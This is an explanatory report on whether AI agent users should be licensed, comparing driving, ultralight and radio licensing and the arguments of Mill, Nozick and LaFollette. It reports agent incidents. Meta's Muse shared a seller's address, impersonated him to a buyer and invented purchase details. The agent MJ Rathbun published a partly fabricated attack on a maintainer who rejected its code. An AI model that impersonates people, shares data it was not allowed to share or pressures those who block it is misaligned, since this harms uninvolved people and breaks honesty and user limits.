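# Licensing people for activities that put others at risk, and whether it fits AI agents

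## What a license is and why it now comes up for AI agents

A license is permission that a person must get before they can lawfully do something, and that the issuer can refuse or withdraw. Governments license people to drive cars, fly aircraft, own guns and transmit by radio, largely because these activities can harm third parties, meaning people affected by an activity they neither chose nor agreed to. Using AI agents is now another candidate for licensing. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Meta have offered the public agents that send messages, fill in forms and buy things on a person's behalf. Anyone who accepts the company's terms can start one. A 2024 proposal would have required people to pass an exam before starting one.

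Self-authorization means deciding to carry out a risky activity without anyone else's permission. People can do this where no license is required. An adult can ride a bicycle in city traffic, for example, without asking anyone. To drive a car, she must first show the state that she can drive, and the state can withdraw its permission if she drives drunk.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a commentary by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes a license as an act of exclusion, because the law bars anyone without one from the activity. The holder takes on duties along with the privilege. One of its examples is the English Ale Houses Act of 1552, which required a publican to have a license and made him answerable for how people behaved in his pub.

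Several other legal arrangements resemble licenses but serve different purposes. Registration records who does or owns something, without testing whether they should be allowed to. For example, a license plate links a car to its owner, who may not be able to drive. Product approval is a check on the machine rather than its user, and anyone may use a machine that passes. Brookings gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC standards because it gave off a weak radio signal, though children needed no approval to play with it. License by rule is permission the law gives to everyone who follows stated conditions, with no application. American families, for instance, may use walkie-talkies on the assigned channels at the permitted power without taking an exam or filling out a form.

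"Licensing AI" can mean any of these arrangements, and they treat a reckless user differently. Registration helps to trace the user afterwards but does not prevent them from starting. Product approval does not assess the user, and license by rule lets them operate until they break a condition. Only a license in the strict sense requires a decision about the person before they can begin the activity.

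The table compares the US versions of four such regimes.

| Regime | What triggers the requirement | Who issues the license | What the issuer checks | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving a motor vehicle on public roads | The state's motor-vehicle agency | Age, eyesight, knowledge of traffic law, skill on the road | Other road users and passengers |
| Flying | Piloting an aircraft, very light "ultralights" excepted | The Federal Aviation Administration | Age, medical fitness, knowledge, logged training, skill in a flight test | Passengers, other aircraft, people on the ground |
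| Firearms (some states only) | Buying, owning or carrying a gun, depending on the state | Usually state police, local police or a sheriff | Age, criminal record, often mental-health history, sometimes safety training | Anyone the holder might shoot, including the holder |
| Amateur radio | Transmitting on amateur frequencies | The FCC | Knowledge of the rules and of radio practice, in a written exam | Other users of the radio spectrum |

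Licenses differ in what they check. A driving examiner rides with the applicant and watches them drive. An applicant for an amateur-radio license answers multiple-choice questions and needs no experience with a transmitter. A firearms license can depend entirely on the applicant's past. Switzerland, for example, runs a background check but doesn't require safety training. In many US states, an adult doesn't need a permit to buy a gun. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run a background check at the sale, but passing it doesn't give the buyer a license.

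License requirements are also narrower than they look. For example, anyone may listen to amateur radio, but people need a license to transmit, since transmitting can interfere with other people's use.

### What a personal agent does

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent can go on to act. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email as an example. An agent can in theory read an incoming message, work out what its user would want to answer, and send the reply, rather than just help draft it. A high-autonomy agent is an AI system that takes many steps with real effects without asking a person to approve each step. The user is the individual who starts the agent, sets its task and gives it access. The provider is the company that makes the agent or offers it as a service.

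OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on September 29, 2026. Each has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). It can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to it (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Until December 2, individuals needed a $100-a-month subscription. Now the $20 plan is enough, and OpenAI has extended the service to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

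OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples of what a Dot does. It notices that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. It finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It rearranges the shifts at a volunteer event, or keeps looking for customers for the user's small side business. Nearly all of these tasks involve someone who did not choose to deal with an agent, such as a shop, a volunteer or a stranger who receives a message.

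Users partly decide how much a Dot does unsupervised. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says users give Dots goals and define what they may do on their own, and it lists custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that a Dot can fill in saved passwords with permission and go through a checkout, but the user still approves every purchase. The same product may therefore have high autonomy when it handles correspondence and less when it shops. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, which users will be able to copy into conversations with other people.

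Meta's Muse came out on September 8, three weeks before Dots, at first only in the United States. Users reach it through its own app or through WhatsApp. ABC News reports that Muse can send an email, book travel, or take on something as large as setting up a new business. The user states a goal, Muse helps draw up a plan, and then it continues the work by itself, opening a browser, filling in forms and negotiating. Users must be 18 or over, but this requirement involves no test of whether they understand what the agent might do.

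CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's AI agent, in a month and a half. By comparison, the FCC oversees a little over three million licenses of all kinds, from television stations to amateur radio operators, according to Brookings. An account is not proof of regular use, but people do seem to be spending money through Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Meta's chief executive had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

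Agents do not always do what their users intend. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers and spotted what employees wanted to drink, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved a good deal since, but the lesson Gardhouse and colleagues draw about unevenness does not depend on the agent being weak. Claude handled much of the job competently and failed where nobody expected it to.

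### The law as it stands

No country appears to require an individual to hold a license before running an AI agent. This finding is provisional, and anyone drafting a law should check the newest rules in China, South Korea and the US states before relying on it. China already requires AI services to check their users' names, but that is closer to registration than to licensing.

The European Union has the most developed AI legislation, but it mostly does not address private users. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, builds on EU product-safety law. It bans some practices outright and requires checks on "high-risk" systems, so it is in large part a scheme of product approval. Most of its duties fall on providers, with fewer on deployers, roughly the people or organizations that put a system to use.

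The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body using an AI system under its authority, unless the use occurs "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) also exempts individuals whose use is purely personal from deployers' obligations. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but left Article 2(10) unchanged, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows.

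Someone who has a Dot search for an apartment and write to landlords is not a deployer, and the Act gives her no duties. A rental agency that uses the same Dot to answer her is a deployer. Using a Dot for a small business on the side, one of OpenAI's examples, falls somewhere between the two and is probably professional use once the business has customers. A user could become a deployer in an afternoon without changing anything about the agent.

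Crossing it would change little for her now. The Act's heavier requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which are defined by their intended purpose (in education or the administration of justice, for instance) and not by their autonomy. Those requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, deployers' only duties that concern an agent's performance are to keep logs and to monitor it. They find this worrying, because the deployer decides which tools and permissions an agent gets and may have more control over it in use than anyone else. A private user makes the same decisions and may have the same control, but has none of these duties.

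Private use can still harm others despite the exclusion. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer, depending on the type of system. Those people get some protection through the provider's obligations. European Commission guidance confirms that the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026 to agents intended to interact with people or to generate content. General law also applies, so a user who commits fraud through an agent still commits fraud. But Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that contract, agency, liability and consumer law were not designed with autonomous agents in mind. These laws also mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and they don't require users to get permission beforehand.

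### The 2024 proposal for an "AI Driver's Licence"

The most detailed proposal for requiring permission first dates from 2024, before personal agents reached the mass market. It would require every user of an "advanced AI system" to hold an "AI Driver's Licence". Its proposers had studied the British driver's license, the Swiss firearm license and two private arrangements: the terms of service of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and an online ethics course that many institutions require of researchers who handle patients' data. The proposed license looks more like the ethics course than like either government license.

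An applicant would study the safe and ethical use of AI for five to twelve hours, probably online, and pass an exam. With identity checks also online, the license could be issued immediately. It would cost little, and a government might pay the fee at first to give people less reason to evade the rule. One class of license would cover all advanced systems, because the proposers thought AI was changing too fast for separate classes like those for cars and trucks. They left out background checks, which would have added cost and delay and made the scheme less acceptable. They preferred a license without an expiry date but conceded that rapid progress might justify one.

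An international organization such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements for a license, independent organizations would teach and examine applicants, and governments would conduct audits and punish violations. Companies offering advanced AI systems would have to check that each customer had a license. Companies that skipped the check and users without a license would face penalties.

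The proposers aimed the license at malicious use and at carelessness within organizations, and they presented it as one layer of protection among several. They admitted that it would not make a model behave safely for a well-behaved user, and that people might switch to services abroad.

Another difficulty with agents is deciding when a license is required. The proposal would require one for whatever the AI Act counts as high-risk, which may or may not include a personal agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer is not enough. Whether a Dot's user needed a license could then depend on how OpenAI had written these documents, and hardly at all on what the user had told the Dot to do.

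Readers objected mainly to compulsion. One argued that a license requirement is ultimately a threat of force against whoever disobeys, and that this alone is reason enough to reject the idea. The same reader doubted that the exam would ever measure expertise. He or she expected committees and pressure groups to fill it with arbitrary rules, businesses to use it against competitors, and an international body to give China and Russia a vote on what software people elsewhere may have.

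The complaint about force applies equally to driver's licenses, which few people want to abolish, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever wants to require a license. The worry about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss. Brookings describes a similar problem in American broadcasting, where licenses once carried expectations of fairness and diversity of voices that eroded or vanished at the industry's urging. The parallel is loose, because broadcasters were companies holding scarce frequencies, while anyone can earn the proposed permit in a weekend. But the proposal has its own weakness. It lets independent organizations compete to issue licenses, and its proposers expected the cheapest and most convenient ones to do best, so examiners would have little reason to fail anyone.

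Licensing AI developers is a separate idea, though people often confuse the two. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the license. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar call. Under that scheme, OpenAI would need a license but the person running a Dot would not. The AI Driver's Licence proposes licensing that person instead and leaving developers free to train what they like. Proposals to register providers are closer to Altman's, since they also apply to companies.

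Brookings opposes licensing developers, arguing that it would protect incumbents from competition and miss the smaller open models that anyone can download and modify. The competition objection is weaker against licensing users, who gain no market by keeping other users out, although the 2024 proposers worried that their scheme might deepen existing monopolies. The objection about open models applies to both kinds of license, because someone who runs a downloaded model on her own computer has no provider to ask her for a license.

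## Who bears the risk that a person takes

A person can accept a risk for herself but not for anyone else. Someone who climbs a cliff without a rope has decided that the climb is worth the danger, and if she falls, she has no complaint against anyone. A hiker on the path below has made no such decision. The climber can't consent for him, because it is his life at risk, and he gets none of the pleasure of the climb. She may also take more risk than the two of them would have agreed on, since he bears part of the danger.

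A person could ask those she puts at risk for their consent first, but often nobody knows in advance who they will be. A driver cannot ask everyone she might hit. Similarly, a user who lets an AI agent choose which sellers, landlords or other strangers to contact doesn't know whom to ask.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do or not do something only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. His example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the officer should warn him and let him decide, since only he knows how much he wants to get across.

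Mill thought that some losses do not justify interference. Candidates who lose a competitive examination, for example, have no right to be spared the disappointment unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. An AI agent that gets its user an apartment by answering the advertisement first disappoints the other applicants in the same way. But if the agent invents a reference from a previous landlord, the new landlord who relies on that reference has a real complaint.

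### The ultralight exemption

One US aviation rule comes close to Mill's line. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots but exempts those who fly ultralights, very small aircraft that developed from hang gliders. Under *Part 103* of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, 1982), an ultralight pilot can be any age and needs no pilot certificate, medical certificate or experience. The owner doesn't have to register the aircraft or have its design inspected.

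The exemption covers only ultralights with a single occupant, flown for sport or recreation. A powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds empty, carry no more than five gallons of fuel and be unable to exceed 55 knots (about 63 miles per hour) in level flight. The pilot may not fly over an open-air crowd or a congested part of a town, must give way to all aircraft, and needs permission from air traffic control to enter the airspace around busy airports. The exemption is a license by rule, like the one for walkie-talkies.

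The FAA's *FAR Part 103* (1982) uses consent to justify limiting ultralights to a single seat. Someone who chooses to fly alone, without qualifications, in an uncertified machine presumably knows the risks. A passenger from the general public may not, and will probably assume that the pilot is qualified. The FAA compared ultralight pilots to scuba divers and moped riders, who are responsible for their own safety. It viewed them as taking personal risks "which do not affect others not involved in the activity".

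The FAA knew that ultralight pilots did not always risk only themselves. It had written the ultralight rule partly because ultralights kept getting in the way of other aircraft. In March 1981, a twin-engine plane flew between two unlit ultralights at night, just off the end of a Florida runway. The next month, the captain of a Western Airlines 727 reported a near miss close to Phoenix. In May, a pilot flying on instruments in California had to swerve to avoid an ultralight at 7,000 feet. The rule limits where ultralights may fly so that their pilots put only themselves at risk. The FAA banned flights over towns, for instance, because nobody had checked the machines or the people flying them.

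The weight limit was based less on principle. The FAA first proposed 155 pounds. After manufacturers and pilots objected, it raised the limit for powered ultralights to 254 pounds, partly because most models on sale weighed less than that. Canada, England and Australia had a class of aircraft with a lower limit of 220 pounds and still required its pilots to have licenses. The American exemption was therefore a choice about how much risk to tolerate, and the FAA presented it as provisional. It asked ultralight clubs and manufacturers to set up their own pilot tests and registers, and warned that it might regulate further if they didn't.

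The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, was dissatisfied with the results. Its *Safety Recommendation(s) A-85-11 through -14* (1985) drew on 177 ultralight accidents between March 1983 and September 1984, in which 93 people died. Eighty percent damaged no property, and most happened away from controlled air traffic. These findings support the FAA's view that the pilot bears most of the risk.

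Accident figures leave out near misses, so the NTSB also looked at 34 incidents that people had reported to a NASA database. Thirty were near-collisions or similar conflicts with aircraft, and 13 of these involved aircraft that carried passengers. Eighteen of the 34 reports came from the four and a half years before the rule took effect, and 16 came from a period of less than two years afterwards. The number of ultralights was growing, and such reports are too incomplete to give an accident rate, but the rule had clearly not kept ultralights away from other aircraft.

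The NTSB also found people using ultralights to herd sheep, patrol farmland, do police surveillance and give rides to paying passengers. These uses all broke the rule, and the NTSB argued that they undermined the FAA's reason for leaving ultralights alone. It pointed out that gliding and ballooning are sports too, yet their pilots need certificates. Few owners and manufacturers had joined the voluntary programs. Because there was no register of owners, safety warnings often didn't reach people who had bought their ultralights second-hand.

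The NTSB recommended pilot certification, registration and airworthiness standards. More than forty years later, Part 103 still requires none of them. The exemption works only if its limits keep the danger on the pilot, and the NTSB's evidence shows that people tend to cross those limits when they find an ultralight useful.

### Three users of agents

An agent with no access to other people is like a person who does a risky activity away from towns. A very capable agent on an isolated computer may endanger only its user, while a weaker one with an email account can repeatedly bother strangers.

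A user runs an agent that edits files on a laptop with no internet connection. It might delete her photographs or ruin the only draft of her thesis. She chose to run it and she bears the loss, much like an ultralight pilot who crashes in an empty field. Under Mill's principle, the government may require a warning label but has no reason to make her get permission. The answer changes if the files are her clients' tax records, because her clients could then lose something too. It also changes once she connects the laptop to the internet, which she can do in a few seconds without anyone else noticing.

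Another user gives her agent an email account and a payment card. If the agent overpays for a vacuum cleaner, she bears most of the loss. But its messages go to people who never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know they are dealing with one.

In September 2026, Meta's Muse arranged a sale for a man in Toronto without his knowledge, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account of the case. The buyer, Usman, asked about a keyboard that Matt Robb had listed on Facebook Marketplace. Muse answered, agreed on a price and gave him Robb's address. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb was not at home and knew nothing about the visit. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later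 he received an apology, also written as if by Robb.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but said he had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. He bore some of the risk himself, since a stranger now knew where he lived. Usman lost part of an evening. He told the Guardian he had thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. This puts him in the position of the FAA's passenger, who assumes that a qualified person is in charge.

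Other problems with Muse have had little to do with what its user decided. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), internal company posts described Muse getting into encrypted personal messages, making up information about purchases and sending users chats that seemed to be meant for other people. When Muse sends someone's private chat to a stranger, the product causes the harm, and licensing the stranger would not have prevented it.

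A user puts the widest range of people at risk when their agent can post in public and work on other people's servers, because such an agent can hurt people with whom the user has no dealings. The best-documented example involves an agent called MJ Rathbun, in an incident that the AI Incident Database dates to February 11, 2026. The agent's operator, who remains anonymous, had set it up to find and fix errors in scientific software. It offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's background and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words, which included some invented facts. Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

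The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". The Decoder reports that he apologized to Shambaugh and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. By his own account, he supervised the agent very little. When it told him about comments on its work, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and directed it not to stand down if it was right. After people objected to the post, he told the agent only to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

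The operator had been more careful about his own safety. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak his personal data. He also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions limited the operator's own risk, and the remaining risk fell on Shambaugh.

It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. According to The Shamblog, the post went up eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, which makes it less likely that a person was at the keyboard. Shambaugh, the victim, estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He had no logs from the operator's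 side. In all three cases, the post harmed someone who had only rejected a piece of code.

### What a risk to others justifies

Under Mill's principle, the government may step in when an activity endangers third parties, but that does not mean it should require a license. Mill himself preferred a lighter measure for poisons, which people wanted for legitimate uses such as killing rats as well as for murder.

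Parliament had considered a stricter approach two years before his essay appeared. The Spectator's *Sale of Poisons* (1857) describes a bill under which a buyer would have needed a certificate from a doctor, a clergyman or a magistrate. The bill would also have required a witness to the sale and a record, kept by the seller, of the buyer's name and address. Earl Granville, who presented the bill, said that poison caused 500 deaths a year.

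In this report's terms, Mill preferred registration to a license for buying poison. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because honest buyers would always pay more and would sometimes be unable to get the poison at all. He accepted a warning label, since no buyer could wish not to know that it was poison. He also accepted a register of the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose, with a witness when there was no prescription. He thought these formalities would barely affect honest buyers but would make it much harder for a murderer to escape detection.

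Mill supported some licenses. He would have allowed only people of known good conduct to sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would have withdrawn the permission if fights kept breaking out. He would also have let the law punish a man convicted of drunken violence if he got drunk again. Both restrictions fall on people with a particular connection to the danger, whereas requiring a certificate from every buyer of poison would have burdened everyone because of a few.

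With a register of agent users, Shambaugh could have learned who was responsible for MJ Rathbun without waiting for the operator to come forward. But a register works mainly by deterring people who plan to do harm. Careless users don't expect to hurt anyone, so they have little reason to fear being identified. If the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is correct, the operator in his case was careless. Mill's argument therefore supports registration as a first step against deliberate misuse, but leaves more room for requiring a license where the main danger is carelessness.

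The American philosopher Robert Nozick started from an even stronger presumption against interference. He thought that a society may force people only to respect one another's negative rights, meaning rights not to be interfered with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* recounts. Risk is awkward for such a theory, because a risky act may never harm anybody. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considers a simple rule: an act violates someone's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its size reaches a fixed threshold,

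*p* × *H* ≥ *T*.

Nozick found no principled place to set the threshold *T*. People who believe in natural rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates them, so the threshold can't be higher than a penny's worth of harm. But a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10,000 of damage also has an expected harm of one penny, so much ordinary driving would violate somebody's rights.

Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people may forbid someone a risky activity if they make up for the disadvantage to him. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can tell in advance whether he will hurt someone. Forbidding him to drive makes other people safer at his expense, in a society where it is hard to manage without a car, so they must compensate him, for example by paying for taxis. The principle also limits what people can forbid. If the ban is worth less to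 them than the compensation they would owe him, they will not be willing to pay, and he keeps driving.

Nozick did not think that everyone who has to stop a dangerous activity should be compensated. Someone who wants to play Russian roulette on a stranger is owed nothing for being stopped. The same is true of a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones, because neither person ends up worse off than people normally are. Nozick also suggested that the right to forbid an activity may itself depend on paying compensation. This was his reply to the objection that people who have a right to forbid something owe nothing for doing so, and people who lack that right should not forbid it at all. The reply is coherent, but he admitted that he had not worked out the details of the principle and was not completely comfortable using it.

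On Nozick's view, what the government owes a person it refuses a license for an AI agent depends largely on whether having an agent is normal. Most people still manage without one, so today it would probably owe little. That could change quickly, given how many people signed up for Muse in its first weeks. If banks, landlords and employers come to expect everyone to have an agent, being refused a license will be about as great a disadvantage as losing a car is now. Instead of paying compensation in money, the government could let the person keep an agent that asks for approval before it sends anything, much as the epileptic who can't drive gets a taxi.

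Nozick also noticed that acts too minor to worry anyone individually can be dangerous together, although he doubted that banning every such act would be reasonable. One missed meeting over a keyboard hardly justifies a law, but millions of agents that each occasionally mislead a stranger might. Nozick left open what should happen to people who take risks and could not pay for the harm, a question of liability and insurance.

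*Licensing Parents* (LaFollette, 1980) gives the clearest account of when a license is the right response. It argues that the government should license an activity if it can harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and there is a moderately reliable way to test that competence. These conditions apply to drivers and doctors, and LaFollette argued that they also apply to bringing up children. Few people accept his conclusion about parents, which is a reason to treat the conditions as a minimum rather than as proof that a license is wise. They do not cover, for example, whether a milder rule would work as well.

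How far a user meets the condition about harm depends on what the agent can access. The user with the offline laptop hardly meets it, the user whose agent has email and a payment card meets it weakly, and MJ Rathbun's operator met it fully.

The evidence on competence is less clear. Both users had technical knowledge. Robb reviews consumer technology for a living, and MJ Rathbun's operator knew how to isolate a virtual machine and schedule an agent's tasks. But the operator was not in the habit of checking what his agent was about to do to other people, and it is hard to say what Robb should have done differently, apart from not trusting Muse with his listings. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care by users and companies cannot remove the danger that agents pose to third parties. The same doubt applies to licensing, because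 testing users' competence does not protect anyone if careful users cause harm about as often as careless ones.

Agents are furthest from meeting the condition about testing. Nobody has yet shown that an exam can predict which users will run an agent safely. MJ Rathbun's operator might well have passed the exam for the proposed AI Driver's Licence. LaFollette accepted that tests are sometimes wrong. Some good drivers freeze in front of an examiner, and a driving test doesn't measure a sense of responsibility. In his view, a test must be extremely accurate if the activity could do only a little harm and the restriction is heavy, but it can be much less accurate if the possible harm is great and the restriction is light.

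By that standard, a license for every agent user would need a very good test, since most users can do little damage and a refusal could deprive them of a useful tool. A license only for agents that act in public or on other people's servers could rely on a weaker test, because the possible harm is larger and a person who failed could still use an agent at home. But LaFollette thought that if a test is bad enough, the government should stop requiring the license until it has a better one. On his terms, agents with that kind of access are reasonable candidates for licensing, but a license shouldn't be required until there is a test that works.

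## Whether the activity uses up something shared

Usman and Scott Shambaugh could each point to what an agent had done to them, but when an activity uses up something many people share, the victims often can't trace their loss to anyone in particular. For example, if two nearby radio stations transmit on the same wavelength at the same time, a listener may be unable to make out either of them, even if both operators are skilled and mean no harm.

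To address this problem, the US Congress required radio licenses in 1912 but let almost anyone have one. In 1927 it set up a commission that could refuse applicants.

### Amateurs and the Navy

Until late 1912, anyone in the United States could build and use a transmitter. Many amateurs had homemade spark transmitters, which spread their signals across a wide range of wavelengths. Alfred Goldsmith, who worked for the American Marconi company, likened them to careless children banging tin pans.

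The Navy suffered more than most. *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*, White's history of early hobby radio, describes trouble at the naval station in Newport, Rhode Island, as early as 1906. The next year, authorities found they had no legal way to stop an amateur from deliberately interfering with the Washington Navy Yard. When the Boston naval station complained in 1909, some amateurs replied along the lines of "Who ever heard of the navy, anyway?"

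Other amateurs in Boston relayed the Navy's messages when its stations broke down. In Chicago, which had about 800 amateur stations in 1910, amateurs set their own rules and warned that anyone who interfered with commercial stations might find his antennae missing. The Navy was also partly to blame for the interference, because its equipment was primitive. A textbook writer argued in 1909 that the remedy was better tuning, and that driving the amateurs off the air would solve nothing.

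The Navy used an incident involving the destroyer *Terry* to argue for a law. According to Electrician and Mechanic's *Navy to War on Wireless Novices* (1912), the ship radioed for help in a gale, but amateurs in New York who were sending messages to each other kept naval operators from receiving the call for more than an hour. The operators repeatedly asked them to stop, and several amateurs sent back impudent replies. During the delay, the storm disabled the *Terry*'s radio, so the Navy could not learn her exact position. This account comes from an unnamed Navy investigator who wanted a license law, and it gives only the Navy's side.

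The same investigator also described congestion. He estimated that New York had about 500 amateurs, at least half of whom could transmit. On Saturdays and Sundays they sent so many messages that regular business became almost impossible. The Navy had the names of several young men who had interfered with the *Terry*'s message, but it could hardly blame any one amateur for the weekend congestion.

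The sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 added to the pressure for a radio law. Some bills would have banned amateur transmitters. In August, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912), usually known as the Radio Act of 1912. It let amateurs keep transmitting but barred them from wavelengths above 200 meters, which kept them off the 300 and 600 meters that ships mainly used. It also limited them to one kilowatt of power, or half a kilowatt within five nautical miles of a naval or military station.

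Other rules applied to nearly every private station. Operators had to stop sending when they heard a distress signal, and otherwise use no more power than the message needed. Each station needed a licensed supervisor, an early version of today's control operator. Anyone who interfered on purpose faced a fine of up to $500, a year in prison, or both.

Amateurs could not reach very far at a wavelength of 200 meters. By the 1920s, many people believed that officials had chosen the limit to end the hobby. White doubts this, because Hugo Gernsback, a magazine publisher and one of the amateurs' loudest supporters, said the limit was his idea. Amateur radio also grew steadily under the new law. The Act reduced interference mainly by limiting how amateurs transmitted, and it turned few of them away.

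### When every station had a license

The 1912 license was closer to registration than to a license in the strict sense. The House committee that recommended the bill said it gave the government no discretion over who got a license. As the judges noted in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the bill provided for "an enumeration of the wireless stations", much like the existing system for documenting merchant ships.

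This worked less well once commercial broadcasting began in 1920. A message to a ship lasts a few minutes, while a broadcaster may want the same wavelength every evening. Herbert Hoover, who issued the licenses as Secretary of Commerce, refused one in 1921 because he expected the station to interfere with others. In the *Intercity* case, an appeals court ruled that he had to license anyone who met the Act's requirements.

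Hoover believed he could still write conditions into a license. In 1925 he allowed the Zenith Radio Corporation to broadcast only from 10 p.m. to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric's station in Denver did not want the time. Zenith broadcast at other times and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), the District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found for the company. The judge held that Congress had written the regulations into the Act itself and had withheld from the Secretary of Commerce the power to add more. He also doubted that Congress could let Hoover divide airtime between two companies without giving him a standard to follow.

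The Justice Department soon came to the same conclusion about Hoover's powers. Broadcasters could now ignore the frequencies, power levels and hours in their licenses, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes the widespread interference that followed. New stations kept opening, and the government had to license them all. American broadcasting thus had its worst interference while every lawful station was licensed.

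Congress passed a stopgap law in December 1926. It limited broadcasting licenses to 90 days and required applicants for any radio license to waive any claim to a wavelength based on past use, according to the U.S. Code's *Radio Act of 1927*. The permanent law followed in February 1927 and created the Federal Radio Commission, which the FCC later replaced. The commission could assign frequencies, power and hours, and it had to judge whether each license would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

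Like the 1912 license, the AI Driver's Licence would not limit the number of holders. It might make users more careful, but it would not stop them from crowding a service they all wanted to use.

### Whether scarcity calls for a license at all

In 1943 the US Supreme Court accepted the argument for the 1927 system. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the radio spectrum is too small for everyone who wants to use it and compared regulation of radio to traffic control for cars.

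The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in a 1959 article on the FCC, whose argument Moss and Fein (2003) set out in *Radio Regulation Revisited*. Coase observed that almost everything people use is scarce, and the government doesn't usually decide who gets it. For example, a farmer can't grow wheat on a piece of land while someone else parks cars there. The law prevents that conflict by giving one person the exclusive right to use the land, and buyers then bid for it. Coase thought the government could also define rights to frequencies and auction them.

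Hazlett (1987), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, separates two decisions that the 1927 Act combined. The first defines which frequencies stations may use, where and when, so that they don't interfere. The second determines who gets each of these rights. Only the first prevents interference, and only if the holder can have intruders punished. Hazlett compares thinking otherwise to believing that the government must own or license all houses to keep trespassers out of your backyard.

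Hazlett also argues that courts had already begun to create such rights. In November 1926, an Illinois judge heard a complaint by the Tribune Company's established station against a newer one, Oak Leaves. He ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the Tribune's frequency, on the principle that whoever uses a frequency first gains a right to it, as a homesteader does with land. Congress demanded its waivers from license applicants only weeks later. In *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (Hazlett, 1998), Hazlett concludes that lawmakers acted to head off these property rights. Their action protected established broadcasters from newcomers and gave politicians influence over broadcasters.

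The commission used its power for more than preventing interference. In 1930 it took away a Los Angeles preacher's license because his attacks on public officials and rival clergymen were "sensational rather than instructive".

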